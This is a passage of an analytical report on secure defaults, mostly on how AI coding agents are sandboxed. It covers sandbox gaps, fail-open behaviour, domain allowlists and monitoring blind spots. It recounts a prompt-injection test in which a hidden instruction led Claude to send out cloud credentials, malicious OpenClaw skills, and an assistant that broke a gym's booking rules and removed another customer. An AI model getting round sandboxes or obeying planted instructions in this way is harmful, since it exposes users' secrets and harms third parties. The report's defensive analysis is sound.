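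Changing a setting for everyone at once can do more damage than the old setting did. Microsoft sensibly compromised by turning on multifactor authentication only for older tenants that had never changed their security settings. A vendor that can't tell which customers have changed their settings can at least announce a date for switching existing installations when it changes the default for new ones, which gives customers a reason to prepare.

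### Exceptions that outlast their purpose

Chrome's two-minute exception for cookies was supposed to be temporary, but Google gave no date for ending it. Khodayari and Pellegrino showed how an attacker could use it. The attacker's page opens a log-in service such as Google's or Facebook's, which automatically logs the visitor in to the target site again. The target site then issues a new cookie, and for two minutes the attacker can forge requests as they could before the new default. The researchers found six log-in services that allowed this, and 49% of the top 10,000 sites used at least one of them.

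Google handled the exceptions for company administrators better. It offered one that restored the old behaviour for a list of websites and another that restored it for all websites, and it recommended the list. It also postponed a trial on business computers until both were available. Google promised to keep the exceptions for at least 12 months after Chrome 80 came out, and after the rollback it extended this to at least July 2021. When a vendor publishes an end date, administrators know that the exception is temporary, even if the vendor later moves the date. In 2021 Google removed the switches that let individual users turn the rule off.

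Scattered evidence suggests that a minority of people use overrides if the default suits most people. Before the cookie change, about 2% of Chrome users had chosen to block all cross-site cookies, according to measurements on the Chromium mailing list. Only about 35% of these users had made an exception for any site. Because they chose the strict setting, they were probably more tolerant of broken pages than people who get it by default.

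Website developers overrode the new cookie default in a similar proportion of cases, but the most popular sites did so far more often. By March 2021, 3.7% of the top 500,000 sites used the None label, compared with 18% of the top 1,000. Large sites are more likely to have advertising and log-in services that need cross-site cookies. The label applies to one cookie at a time, so sites in the 18% may still have left their most sensitive cookies protected. Four out of five of the top 500,000 sites had no label at all and depended entirely on the browser's default.

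Developers sometimes override a browser's default without choosing to. They often build websites with a framework, which is ready-made code that handles tasks such as setting cookies. Khodayari and Pellegrino found that 24% of the frameworks they examined could downgrade the browser's protection by default when a developer used them to set a cookie. The developer might never have heard of SameSite. Google could not fix this by changing Chrome alone, because Chrome cannot distinguish a label set by the framework from one a person chose.

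## What AI agent platforms confine by default

Google could tighten Chrome's cookie default for every website because it controlled the browser. AI agent vendors have similar control over what their agents can do on a customer's computer, and many have built sandboxes to restrict them. Coding agents write and run software for programmers, so they need to run many commands. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported in October that four well-known coding agents had built-in sandboxes: Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Some vendors turn the sandbox on by default and others leave it off, and sandboxes can differ considerably in what they protect.

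### From the model's request to a running command

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to run a project's tests. The language model can't run them itself. As the University of Vermont explains in its guide to Claude Code, the model requests a tool, and the tool carries out the action. If permission prompts are the only protection, this happens in four steps:

1. The model writes a request to run the test command.
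2. The agent program compares the text of the command with its rules about what to allow, refuse or ask about.
3. If the rules require a question, the program shows the command to the user.
4. The user approves, and the operating system starts the command with all of the user's own access.

The user sees the text of an agent's command but not everything it will do. A test command usually runs other code, including third-party libraries. If that code copies the user's saved passwords to a remote server, the operating system allows it because the user could have done the same. Stricter rules about the command's text don't help much. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, says that blocking one command cannot reliably prevent an action because an agent can write the command for it in too many other ways.

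To sandbox the command, the agent program has the operating system start it with reduced permissions. OpenAI explains that these limits also apply to every program the command starts. The tests can read the project and write their results there. If a library tries to change a file elsewhere or contact a server, the operating system blocks the attempt and the command gets an error. The agent can then request more access from the user.

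According to Anthropic, Claude Code decides whether to allow a command based on its text before it runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process. The sandbox therefore still restricts a command that does more than its name suggests. It also noticeably reduces interruptions by letting the agent run routine commands without asking.

### What each mechanism restricts

Agent vendors mostly build their sandboxes from mechanisms that existed for other purposes. The kernel in the table is the core of an operating system and controls files, memory and devices.

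| Mechanism | Where it runs | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | macOS | The files and network connections that a command and its child processes can use |
| bubblewrap | Linux | The parts of the computer that a command can see, including whether it sees a network at all |
| Landlock | Linux | The files and folders that a command can open |
| seccomp | Linux | The kinds of request that a command can make to the kernel |
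| Container | Mostly Linux | Programs get their own files and processes but usually share the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | Most systems | Programs get a separate operating system with its own kernel, and see only the host files that someone shares |

Linux sandboxes usually combine several of these. Seccomp can block a dangerous kind of request, but it can't easily filter requests by file. Cursor, another code editor with built-in agents, therefore uses Landlock for files and seccomp for unsafe requests (Haugland, 2026, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*). Codex uses bubblewrap with seccomp, and OpenAI's *Permissions* lists Landlock as a fallback for systems where that combination does not fully work.

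A virtual machine gives the strongest separation but is awkward to run on programmers' own computers. Cursor rejected virtual machines on Macs because they started too slowly and used too much memory, and containers because they can run only Linux programs. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* adds that many programmers have customized their laptops, and recreating that setup in a container takes effort. Codex therefore confines commands within the existing setup. Cursor does the same on Macs with Seatbelt, which has been deprecated since 2016, though Chrome still depends on it too.

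Agents have been harder to sandbox on Windows because it lacked a ready-made mechanism for doing so. According to Haugland, most of its existing mechanisms suit browsers rather than general programming tools. Cursor and Zed run their Linux sandboxes inside WSL, a Linux system that works within Windows. Claude Code's sandbox requires WSL 2, and without it Claude Code runs Windows commands unsandboxed. OpenAI wrote its own Windows sandbox, whose strongest form uses separate low-privilege user accounts and firewall rules. Its fallback form has weaker network isolation. Two customers using the same agent and settings can therefore have different protection because their computers differ.

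### Why file limits and network limits depend on each other

Limits on where an agent can write and on its network access can each fail without the other. An agent that can write only inside its project but can contact any server can still read the user's passwords and send them away. If it has no network access but can write anywhere, it can change a program that the user later runs with full access, and that program can use the network. Anthropic therefore advises customers who loosen one limit to check that they haven't undone the other.

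For the same reason, Codex and Claude Code protect certain files inside the project folder. Codex keeps its own settings folder read-only, along with the folder used by Git, the program that tracks changes to code. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing the files it loads settings and code from, and users cannot exempt individual files.

This protection is necessarily incomplete, because a coding agent writes code that somebody will run. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could alter a library inside the project, which the user's editor might then run outside the sandbox. Reviewing the agent's changes helps, but the usual list of changes omits some of these files.

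A sandbox can control outbound traffic by blocking a command's network access except through a proxy. Claude Code's proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks each destination's name against a list of allowed domains. Programs that don't use the proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect even to allowed destinations, so a programmer whose tests need a database has a legitimate reason to run them outside the sandbox.

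The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex runs in containers on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases. During set-up, the container can download libraries and use any passwords or keys the customer has supplied. Before the agent starts, Codex removes these secrets and, unless the customer has enabled internet access, cuts the connection. Many projects need the network mainly to install libraries, so cutting it off after set-up probably preserves most of the convenience of having access.

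### Which sandboxes are on

Codex, Zed and Claude Cowork ship with their sandboxes on. Zed turned its sandbox on for all users with release 1.14. Codex recommends a mode that lets the agent edit a project's files if the project has version control, which records changes so that people can undo them. In other folders it recommends read-only mode, presumably because mistakes there are harder to reverse.

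Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selects and a folder of Claude's own settings. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that office workers shouldn't have to judge shell commands, so they need a boundary that is always on. Anthropic considers programmers better able to judge them, which may be why Claude Code's sandbox is still opt-in, although the company also found that programmers soon paid less attention to approval prompts.

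Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and users turn it on by typing /sandbox. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, also leaves its sandbox off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. One of its optional modes confines group chats but not the user's main conversation. That seems a sensible compromise, since other people can write in a group chat.

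GitLab, which hosts companies' code, runs some of its Duo agents on the machines that build and test that code. It sandboxes these agents automatically if the machine and its software support sandboxing.

| Product and date of information | Sandbox | Files | Network | If the sandbox cannot start | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer, May to November 2026 | On | Reads most of the computer, writes to the project and temporary folders | Off | Refuses to run commands under rules it cannot enforce | User approves an action or selects full access |
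| Claude Code, October 2026 | Off | Once on: reads most of the computer, writes to the project and a temporary folder | Once on: normally asks about each new domain | Runs commands without it | User approves a retry or exempts a command |
| Claude Cowork, after April 2026 | On | Only shared folders | Allowed domains | Agent can still reply, but code execution belongs in the virtual machine | User shares folders or adds tools |
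| Cursor, February 2026 | Not stated | Depends on settings, and can block files the user has listed | Usually needs approval | Not stated | User approves a request |
| Zed, release 1.14 | On | Writes to the project, except Git's folder | Off | Not stated, but Windows shells outside WSL have no sandbox | User approves temporary access |
| OpenClaw, July 2026 | Off | Once on: a separate workspace | Once on: none | Refuses if its standard container image is missing | Elevated mode runs commands outside |
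| GitLab Duo, release 19.6 | On where supported | Writes to the project and temporary folder, cannot read SSH keys | A basic list plus approved domains | Runs without it and logs a warning | Group owners and projects can add domains |

Haugland does not say whether Cursor's sandbox is on by default. In February 2026, a third of requests on supported systems ran inside it. The rest ran without it, either because users had not turned it on, had turned it off, or did not have it yet.

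The table omits Google's and Microsoft's defaults because they are unconfirmed. *Linux sandbox*, a thread on Google's developer forum, shows that the Antigravity coding agent has a sandbox on Linux, and Cornelißen lists Copilot among the agents with a built-in sandbox. These sandboxes may still be off for most customers, as the table shows for Claude Code and OpenClaw.

Claude Code and OpenClaw both ship with their sandboxes turned off, so descriptions of their network defaults can be misleading. Anthropic writes that in Claude Code's sandbox the "network is denied by default", but this applies only after the user turns the sandbox on. Until then, an approved command has the same network access as the user. OpenClaw's containers also start with no network access, but OpenClaw doesn't create any containers until someone enables the sandbox.

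### What the boundary leaves out

Even when Claude Code's sandbox is turned on, commands run inside it can by default read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic supplies no list of credentials to block, so users have to name each file or variable themselves. Codex also allows broad reading by default. OpenAI explains that compilers and other tools need files from many places outside the project, and that blocking these would break ordinary work.

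Both companies therefore rely mostly on the network limit for protection. In Codex, a command that reads a password can't send it anywhere unless someone grants network access. In Claude Code, the command can't send it to a new domain without approval, which normally comes from the user. Some modes use an automatic reviewer instead, and one allows new domains without asking unless a stricter setting blocks them. GitLab blocks access to the folder that holds SSH keys, used to log in to other machines. An agent that builds and tests code on a company's server presumably has less need for a person's own keys.

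Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, so if a company blocks a file only in the sandbox settings, the reading tool can still open it. A permission rule against reading the file blocks both the tool and shell commands, because Claude Code applies such rules to the sandbox as well.

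MCP servers create a larger gap. These programs give an agent extra tools, such as a connection to a company database. In Claude Code, local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. So do hooks, which are commands the user has set to run automatically at certain points. Other products differ in what they sandbox.

| Product | Inside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
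| Codex | Shell commands | MCP servers, app connectors, browser control |
| Claude Code | Shell commands | File and web tools, local MCP servers, hooks |
| Claude Cowork | Code the agent runs | The program that controls the agent, local MCP servers |
| Zed | Terminal and web-fetching tools | File-editing tool, MCP servers, agents from other companies |
| OpenClaw, if turned on | Shell commands and file tools | Its main process, tools the user has exempted |

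Software that runs outside the sandbox can still have other protections. Codex has separate controls for MCP servers, and it prompts the user before using a tool whose description marks the action as destructive. But that check relies on the tool's description, whereas the operating system enforces a sandbox regardless of how a program is described.

OpenClaw's optional sandbox covers more of the agent's tools than the sandboxes in Codex, Claude Code or Zed do. A customer who compared products only by whether the sandbox is on by default would miss this. For an individual user, though, the default matters more than coverage, because an optional sandbox doesn't confine any tools until the user turns it on.

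Anthropic states that Claude Code's built-in sandbox alone is not enough for an agent that works unattended, and it offers options that confine more of the agent. *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a separate program, still in beta, that confines the whole agent, including its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. Customers can also run the agent in a container or a virtual machine. These stronger options are also opt-in, and most take more effort to set up.

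### When the sandbox cannot start

Even when a customer has turned on the sandbox, Claude Code by default runs commands unconfined if a required component is missing or if it cannot sandbox commands on that system. Customers can change a setting to make it refuse to start instead. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* described a warning that appeared before commands ran unconfined. The October version mentions the fallback but not the warning, so users may not see one.

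The problem is most likely on Linux, where Claude Code's sandbox needs two extra packages. Recent versions of Ubuntu also have a secure default that stops programs from creating the kind of isolated environment bubblewrap needs until an administrator adds an exception. The person who started the Antigravity thread described similar trouble with Ubuntu's restrictions.

GitLab's sandbox also fails open. If the machine does not let the job create an isolated environment, the agent runs without one and the job log records a warning. GitLab notes that a job can succeed without being protected. People usually read logs after something has gone wrong, so a warning in a successful job's log could go unnoticed for months.

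Failing open reduces the share of attacks that the safer default prevents, which is d in the vendor's inequality. Suppose a sandbox stops 60% of attacks where it runs but cannot start on one machine in five. If it fails open, the agent runs without it on those machines, so the sandbox stops only 48% of attacks overall. Customers on the unprotected machines may also believe they are protected.

Since release 19.6, owners of a GitLab group have been able to make jobs fail if the sandbox is unavailable, and individual projects cannot reverse this setting. But a project that uses its own container image also supplies its own copy of the sandbox program, and GitLab cannot guarantee that the copy works properly.

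On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the selected rules. On Linux and Windows, it may switch to a different or weaker mechanism, but it refuses combinations of rules that the mechanism cannot support. OpenClaw stops and gives instructions if its standard container image is missing, partly because the plain image it could use instead lacks Python, which its file-editing tools need.

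The Antigravity thread shows a drawback of failing closed. After an update in June 2026, every command the user's agent tried to run failed immediately. The user traced this to the sandbox and had already tried the standard fixes. A programmer with a deadline might well turn the sandbox off permanently.

In the first version of Anthropic's Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so nothing worked if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the program that controls the agent outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. Now, if the virtual machine crashes, the agent can still reply and help the user find the fault. Anthropic considered the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls the access that the agent's code has to files and the network.

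### Who can loosen the limits

Some agent vendors have given their riskiest overrides names that warn the user, in line with CISA's advice. Codex's option for removing both the sandbox and the prompts begins with "dangerously", and so does Claude Code's option for skipping prompts. Codex also accepts a shorter name for its option, "yolo", which is much less of a warning.

Most overrides are narrower. In Zed, an agent that needs more access must state what it wants and why, and the user can grant it temporarily. The agent may not ask to change Git's folder, because files there can start programs outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, usually after the user approves. However, if a standing rule already allows the command, the retry needs no further approval. A user who wrote the rule to avoid repeated questions may not realise this.

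A project can also include settings for the agent itself, and a stranger may have written the project. A programmer who downloads code to inspect it would not want that code to control how well the sandbox protects the computer. Claude Code ignores project settings that would turn off file limits. But until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could re-enable retries outside the sandbox after the user had disabled them. Vendors of older products rarely had to decide which settings file to trust, though Office documents with instructions to click "Enable Content" exploited a similar weakness.

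Companies can take these decisions away from individual employees. A Claude Code administrator can require the sandbox, make the program exit if the sandbox is unavailable, and forbid retrying commands outside it. Employees can still exempt particular commands from the sandbox in their own settings. A Codex administrator can list the permission sets that employees may choose. Codex denies any set not on the list, including sets that OpenAI adds in later versions.

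These controls resemble the policy Microsoft offered for Office macros starting in 2016. They can protect a company whose administrators know about them and have time to set them up, but a freelance programmer who installs Claude Code and keeps the default settings gets no sandbox.

### What an allowed domain permits

An agent with no network access cannot download a library or read online documentation, so most users eventually allow some domains. An allowlist of domains is a form of default-deny because it blocks every server that nobody has approved. Anthropic at first thought of its list as a filter on destinations, but changed its mind after an approved connection to its own service carried a user's files to somebody else's account.

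Anthropic now treats each allowed domain as a "capability grant", meaning that the agent can use every function it can reach through that domain. For example, a user might allow a code-sharing website so that the agent can download a library, but the site also lets people upload files. A proxy that checks only the domain name has to allow both downloads and uploads or block both.

By default, Claude Code's proxy does not inspect the contents of encrypted connections, so it cannot filter requests by what they do. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. GitLab adds that an allowed service may itself be able to reach other systems, and an agent that gains control of the service can then reach them too.

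Allowlists also tend to grow. When Claude Code asks about a new domain, the user can allow it for the current session or choose not to be asked again, which also allows it in future sessions. Each approval is probably reasonable by itself, but after a year the list may contain dozens of domains the user has forgotten.

If a Codex user turns on network access for commands without adding domain rules, those commands can contact any public server. Codex's default is stricter than Claude Code's, but turning on this setting removes more protection at once. A user who wants one library could instead approve a single command.

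By default, OpenAI's Codex searches a stored index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. The agent can therefore look up an error message, for example, without giving its commands network access. OpenAI expects the index to reduce prompt injection from live pages, but it still advises users not to trust the results.

When an agent must contact a service directly, a vendor can limit what the agent does there. Anthropic changed Cowork's proxy so that it passes requests to Anthropic's own service only if they carry the credential issued to the agent's virtual machine. The agent can still reach the domain, but it can no longer use somebody else's account there.

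Claude Code can also hide a credential from the commands that need it, but this feature is opt-in. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real key when the request goes to an approved destination. Hostile code that copies the placeholder does not get the real key. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to make the substitution.

Amazon's Strands Box, a sandbox released as a developer preview, goes further and takes account of what the agent has already done. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) gives several examples: one rule blocks outgoing web requests after the agent has read from a folder of customer data, another lets the agent publish code only after the tests pass, and a third caps a payment service at $100 a day. Strands Box refuses any action it checks unless a rule permits it. It does not check reads and writes to files the user has given the agent direct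 access to, so a user who wants a rule to cover a file can't also grant direct access to it.

Rules like these take time to write and add code to the protection itself. Amazon's Marc Brooker acknowledges that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the rules. Anthropic's experience supports this concern. The established mechanisms under its products, such as seccomp and the software that runs virtual machines, have been dependable, but the allowlist proxy that Anthropic wrote itself failed.

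## When agent platforms would adopt sandboxes by default

Codex and Zed turn their sandboxes on by default, while Claude Code and OpenClaw do not, although all four can read hostile text and run commands on a user's computer. The earlier cases suggest six conditions that might explain the difference and indicate when the other two vendors would change their defaults.

### Six conditions and the evidence for them

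The table gives a case that suggests each condition and another in which it was missing.

| Condition | Case that suggests it | What happened where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| People can trace harm to the default | Snowflake required MFA after break-ins to accounts without it | Microsoft still made Recall opt-in before it had harmed anyone |
| The vendor bears part of the loss | Microsoft's Xbox service loses money when attackers steal accounts | memcached's maintainers still turned off UDP within days |
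| People who need the feature have a substitute | Browsers could play video without Flash | Microsoft withdrew its macro block for weeks after customers with shared drives got stuck |
| The vendor can enforce the default on every system it supports | Windows Firewall could run on any XP computer with the service pack | Google still changed Chrome's cookie default, although WebView on Android did not get it |
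| A rule or a large buyer names the setting | British law bans shared passwords on connected devices | MongoDB still limited new databases to local connections |
| Few existing users depend on the old setting | Recall had no users yet | Microsoft still turned off AutoRun for XP and Vista users |

Vendors changed a default without five of these conditions, so those five can't be strictly necessary. The exception, a substitute for the risky feature's legitimate uses, looks close to necessary when many people rely on the feature but matters little when hardly anyone does. This conclusion depends heavily on the macro block's reversal, which lasted only a few weeks.

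In most of the cases, the vendor eventually changed the default. A sample like this can show that a condition isn't necessary, because one counterexample is enough, but it is poor evidence that a condition helps. Suppose nine out of ten vendors that tightened a default had first suffered a well-publicised attack. If 36 out of 40 vendors that kept a risky default had suffered one too, the rate would be 90% in both groups, so the attacks might have made no difference.

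Agent platforms are partly comparable to vendors that resisted secure defaults for years before adopting them. Malicious macros did visible harm from 1995, yet Microsoft kept its one-click button for enabling macros until 2022, so visible harm isn't enough to make a vendor change a default. It seems to bring change fastest when the change is already easy to make, as it was for memcached.

### How a sandbox can save time

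The safer defaults in the earlier cases mostly took something away from users. A sandbox can spare users some approval prompts, because an agent doesn't need to ask before running a command that can do little damage.

Without a sandbox, vendors have mostly relied on permission prompts, which cause approval fatigue: users pay less attention as they answer more prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of prompts, and that the fatigue appeared within weeks of launch. Haugland adds that the fatigue gets worse when engineers run several agents at once and have to switch between their questions.

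The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. Users also refuse commands because the agent has misunderstood the task. To measure attention, Anthropic would have to report what share of the dangerous commands users approved. Its comparison of new and experienced users is more informative. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works, so some of them may be supervising the agent as it runs instead of approving each action.

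Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. A programmer who used to answer 100 prompts a day would answer 16 at Anthropic's rate, or 60 if Cursor's figure applied to prompts.

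Both figures come from vendors describing their own products, and they measure different things, since an agent can stop for reasons other than a permission prompt. Anthropic's employees probably know how to set up Claude Code better than most customers do. Most requests in Cursor still ran outside the sandbox, and the people who used it may have had projects that suited it. But even a 20% reduction in interruptions would make sandboxing an unusual security measure, because users would have a reason to keep it on whether or not they thought about attackers.

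### When the sandbox breaks the work

The saving disappears if the sandbox blocks the tools a project needs. In October 2025, a programmer complained on Cursor's forum, in *How do I disable sandbox when agent wants to run commands?*, that none of his tools for the Go language worked in the sandbox. The agent ignored his standing instruction not to use the sandbox and kept trying to run the tools there, which wasted his time and money. He thought Cursor should use the sandbox only when asked, which suggests that Cursor had turned it on for at least some users. The reply told him to switch to the "Legacy Terminal Tool". He thanked them and presumably lost all of the sandbox's protection because one set of tools didn't work in it.

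Others keep the sandbox but weaken it considerably. The software company makandra lets sandboxed commands use every Unix socket on the computer, as it explains in *Claude Code Sandbox*. Programs on the same machine communicate through these sockets, and makandra's tests needed some of them, but it could not allow only those. The company considers the risk acceptable because otherwise the agent could not do its job properly or would run outside the sandbox more often. That is a reasonable choice for makandra, but some programs accept powerful commands through their sockets, so allowing all of them reduces the sandbox's protection.

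Better engineering can remove some of this trouble. Cursor's engineers also noticed agents repeating a blocked command without asking for more access. They added the responsible restriction to the error messages and, in some cases, a recommendation to ask the user for permission. Agents then recovered much better. Such changes lower c, the cost per affected user in the vendor's inequality, much as Microsoft's longer instructions did for macros.

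Anthropic has meanwhile found another way to reduce prompts: an automated check that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. In Anthropic's own tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that the check would replace most approvals for individual and team subscribers. On 22 October, the company added that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week.

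Auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic describes it as one layer inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". But auto mode also weakens the commercial case for turning the sandbox on, because users who no longer face constant prompts save very little time by adding a sandbox, which can still break a build. Convenience is therefore a reason to turn sandboxes on by default mainly for vendors that would otherwise have to prompt users for approval.

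### What has gone wrong on users' computers

*OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes a rise from about 1,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the public internet to more than 21,000 in under a week at the end of January 2026. An attacker who takes control of an installation can use whatever its owner has connected, such as email or cloud accounts. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reported more than 40,000 exposed installations in the first 24 hours of scanning and flagged as vulnerable 35.4% of those it observed. Later counts range from 63,070 to 135,000, according to longform.social, because the companies measured at different times and in different ways.

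These numbers count exposed installations, not break-ins. Most of the installations Censys found still required a token, which works like a password. But Tenable cites researchers who found many control pages open to anyone.

It is also unclear how far OpenClaw's defaults were to blame. Techzine and Bitdefender reported that OpenClaw accepted connections from every network by default, as MongoDB once did. Censys found that it accepted only local connections, and OpenClaw's *Security* confirms this for ordinary installations. But OpenClaw acknowledges that its container images default to an exposed setting, which may explain part of the disagreement. If so, some owners who put the agent in a container to isolate it made it easier to reach from outside.

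A default sandbox would have prevented little of this. OpenClaw's main process holds the credentials and runs outside the sandbox, so an attacker who takes over that process bypasses the sandbox. One of the flaws OpenClaw fixed on 29 January let commands escape from its container sandbox. Techzine noted that most of the installations researchers identified were still running older versions.

A sandbox would have helped more against malicious skills, which are add-ons that people download to teach OpenClaw new tasks. The SANS Internet Storm Center listed a report of 341 malicious skills. *Multi-User OpenClaw*, the United Nations University's description of a system it built around the agent, states that 12% of community skills contained malicious code. These figures don't show how many people installed the malicious skills. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes a standard container with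 no network access or administrator rights. A skill's code running there couldn't read the owner's other files or send anything out. The sandbox wouldn't help if the owner followed a skill's instructions to install a program by hand, or had allowed network access because the skill needed it.

An agent can cause harm without damaging its user's computer. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, discussed a news report of an August 2026 case in which an assistant asked to book gym classes changed the gym's booking system so that it could reserve them earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. A sandbox would probably not have stopped this, because the agent needed access to the booking system to do its job. The user also had less reason to demand a safer product, because the loss fell on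 a stranger.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several flaws in Claude Code to Anthropic. Three of them let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In the simplest, if a programmer downloaded a project to review and opened it in Claude Code, Claude Code immediately ran any hook that an attacker had put in the project's settings. These were vulnerability reports rather than known attacks. Hooks run outside Claude Code's sandbox, so turning the sandbox on by default would not have stopped the hook from running. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading or running project settings.

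Tests inside AI companies put pressure on vendors, but they don't show how often default settings harm customers. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague an ordinary-looking prompt to paste into Claude Code. A request hidden among the prompt's set-up steps told Claude to read the file that stores Amazon cloud credentials and send it to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped it, because the instruction came from the user. Claude Code's optional sandbox would still have let the agent read the file. It would normally have required the user's approval to connect to the unfamiliar server, but an employee who trusted the email might have given it. Codex turns network access off by default, which would have blocked the transfer unless someone had loosened that setting.

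Malicious skills therefore provide the clearest link between real harm and a sandbox that was off. That link is much weaker than Microsoft's evidence on AutoRun, because Microsoft could count infections before and after a change. Nobody publishes a comparable count of files lost or passwords stolen through unsandboxed agents. OpenClaw usually closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a permission rule, log-in or sandbox. That may be a sensible way to sort bug reports, but it leaves few public records of injections that succeed when the sandbox is off.

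### Whose computers are at risk

Vendors isolate agents much more consistently when the agents run on the vendors' own machines. Claude's chat service runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic says its main concern there was protecting its own infrastructure and keeping customers separate from one another. Anthropic also runs the web version of Claude Code in an isolated sandbox, and OpenAI uses containers for the cloud version of Codex. The sandbox is optional when Claude Code runs on a customer's own computer, where the customer bears most of any damage.

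We would expect this pattern if vendors respond to s, their share of the losses. But hosting also makes isolation easier, because the vendor chooses the operating system and doesn't have to work around each programmer's existing tools. OpenAI turned the sandbox on in the local version of Codex without bearing the customer's losses, so a vendor doesn't need to bear a large share of the losses to turn one on.

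Sales to companies may matter more. Haugland mentions NVIDIA as one of many large customers that Cursor has signed up with its sandbox. Vendors that want such customers have a reason to reassure the customers' security departments, even if an accident would cost the vendor very little.

### Windows, credentials and security monitoring

Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no sandbox on Windows when he joined its team in September 2025. Without a sandbox to enforce limits, users could either approve nearly every command, even one that only read a file, or give Codex full access. OpenAI then wrote its own sandbox for Windows.

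OpenAI had the resources to do this, but smaller vendors may have to wait. Cursor is working with Microsoft to add suitable mechanisms to Windows, which would reduce the work for every vendor. Zed has already turned its sandbox on by default, even though it has none for Windows shells outside WSL. A vendor can therefore protect most users first, as long as it tells the others that they have no protection.

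A company's own security rules can also weaken the sandbox. OpenAI recommends the stronger of its two Windows modes, but an administrator has to approve its set-up. Where company policy blocks this, employees have to use the weaker mode.

Many useful tasks also need the network and an account. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, an add-on that puts OpenClaw behind file and network limits. Its starting list of allowed services includes GitHub, Telegram, a library of code packages and two companies' AI models, and it asks the operator before allowing anything else. Without such a list, new users would probably have to approve a series of requests and might turn off the limits. But the list also lets the agent reach places where it could publish or send private data.

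The strongest sandboxes also make agents harder for companies to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to spot suspicious activity. When their security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software could not inspect what the agent was doing. The agent ran inside a virtual machine, which appeared to the software as a single sealed process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A company might reasonably refuse such a product or run the agent without the virtual machine. Sandboxes built on Seatbelt or bubblewrap should be easier to monitor, because the commands still run as ordinary processes on the computer.

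### Laws, guidance and buyers

The Cyber Resilience Act will require a secure default configuration from December 2027, but it doesn't name sandboxes or AI agents. The new Product Liability Directive covers software however the vendor supplies it, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The classifications below are likely readings of the two laws.

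| Kind of agent | Duty to ship a secure default | Liability to injured consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Sold for use on the customer's computer | Applies | Applies |
| Hosted, and used only through a browser | Mostly does not apply | Applies |
| Open source, with no commercial activity behind it | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Open source, but part of a product that a company sells | Applies to that company | Applies to that company |

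The language model behind a local agent usually runs on the vendor's computers. The Act probably covers that service too, since the agent would stop working without it. OpenClaw's position under the Act depends on whether anyone earns money from it.

Older versions are exempt at first, but agent vendors constantly add features, which often count as substantial modifications. Most agents should therefore come under the duty soon after it begins.

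It is much less certain that an agent with its sandbox off by default would then break the law. Anthropic could argue that auto mode or permission prompts protect programmers well enough. A regulator could point to Anthropic's own figures on the 17% of unwanted actions that auto mode's check misses and on the fatigue that prompts cause. Under the Commission's guidance, the vendor could not defend the default by citing commercial strategy or the cost of supporting users whose builds fail. An agreed standard for coding agents would resolve more of this uncertainty than the general duty can.

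Liability law will protect only some users. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the owner may be able to claim for the lost data, but a freelance programmer who loses a client's code cannot, because the directive excludes data used professionally. Most coding agents do professional work, so this exclusion would often apply. Users who ran the agent with an option called "yolo" would also have a weaker claim.

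Official guidance has begun to cover agents, but it doesn't ask vendors to ship local agents with a sandbox on either. CISA (2026) announced on 1 May that it had published advice with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The "Secure by default" part of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Elsewhere, the agencies recommend isolating agents and mention sandboxing as one way to limit an agent during a phased introduction.

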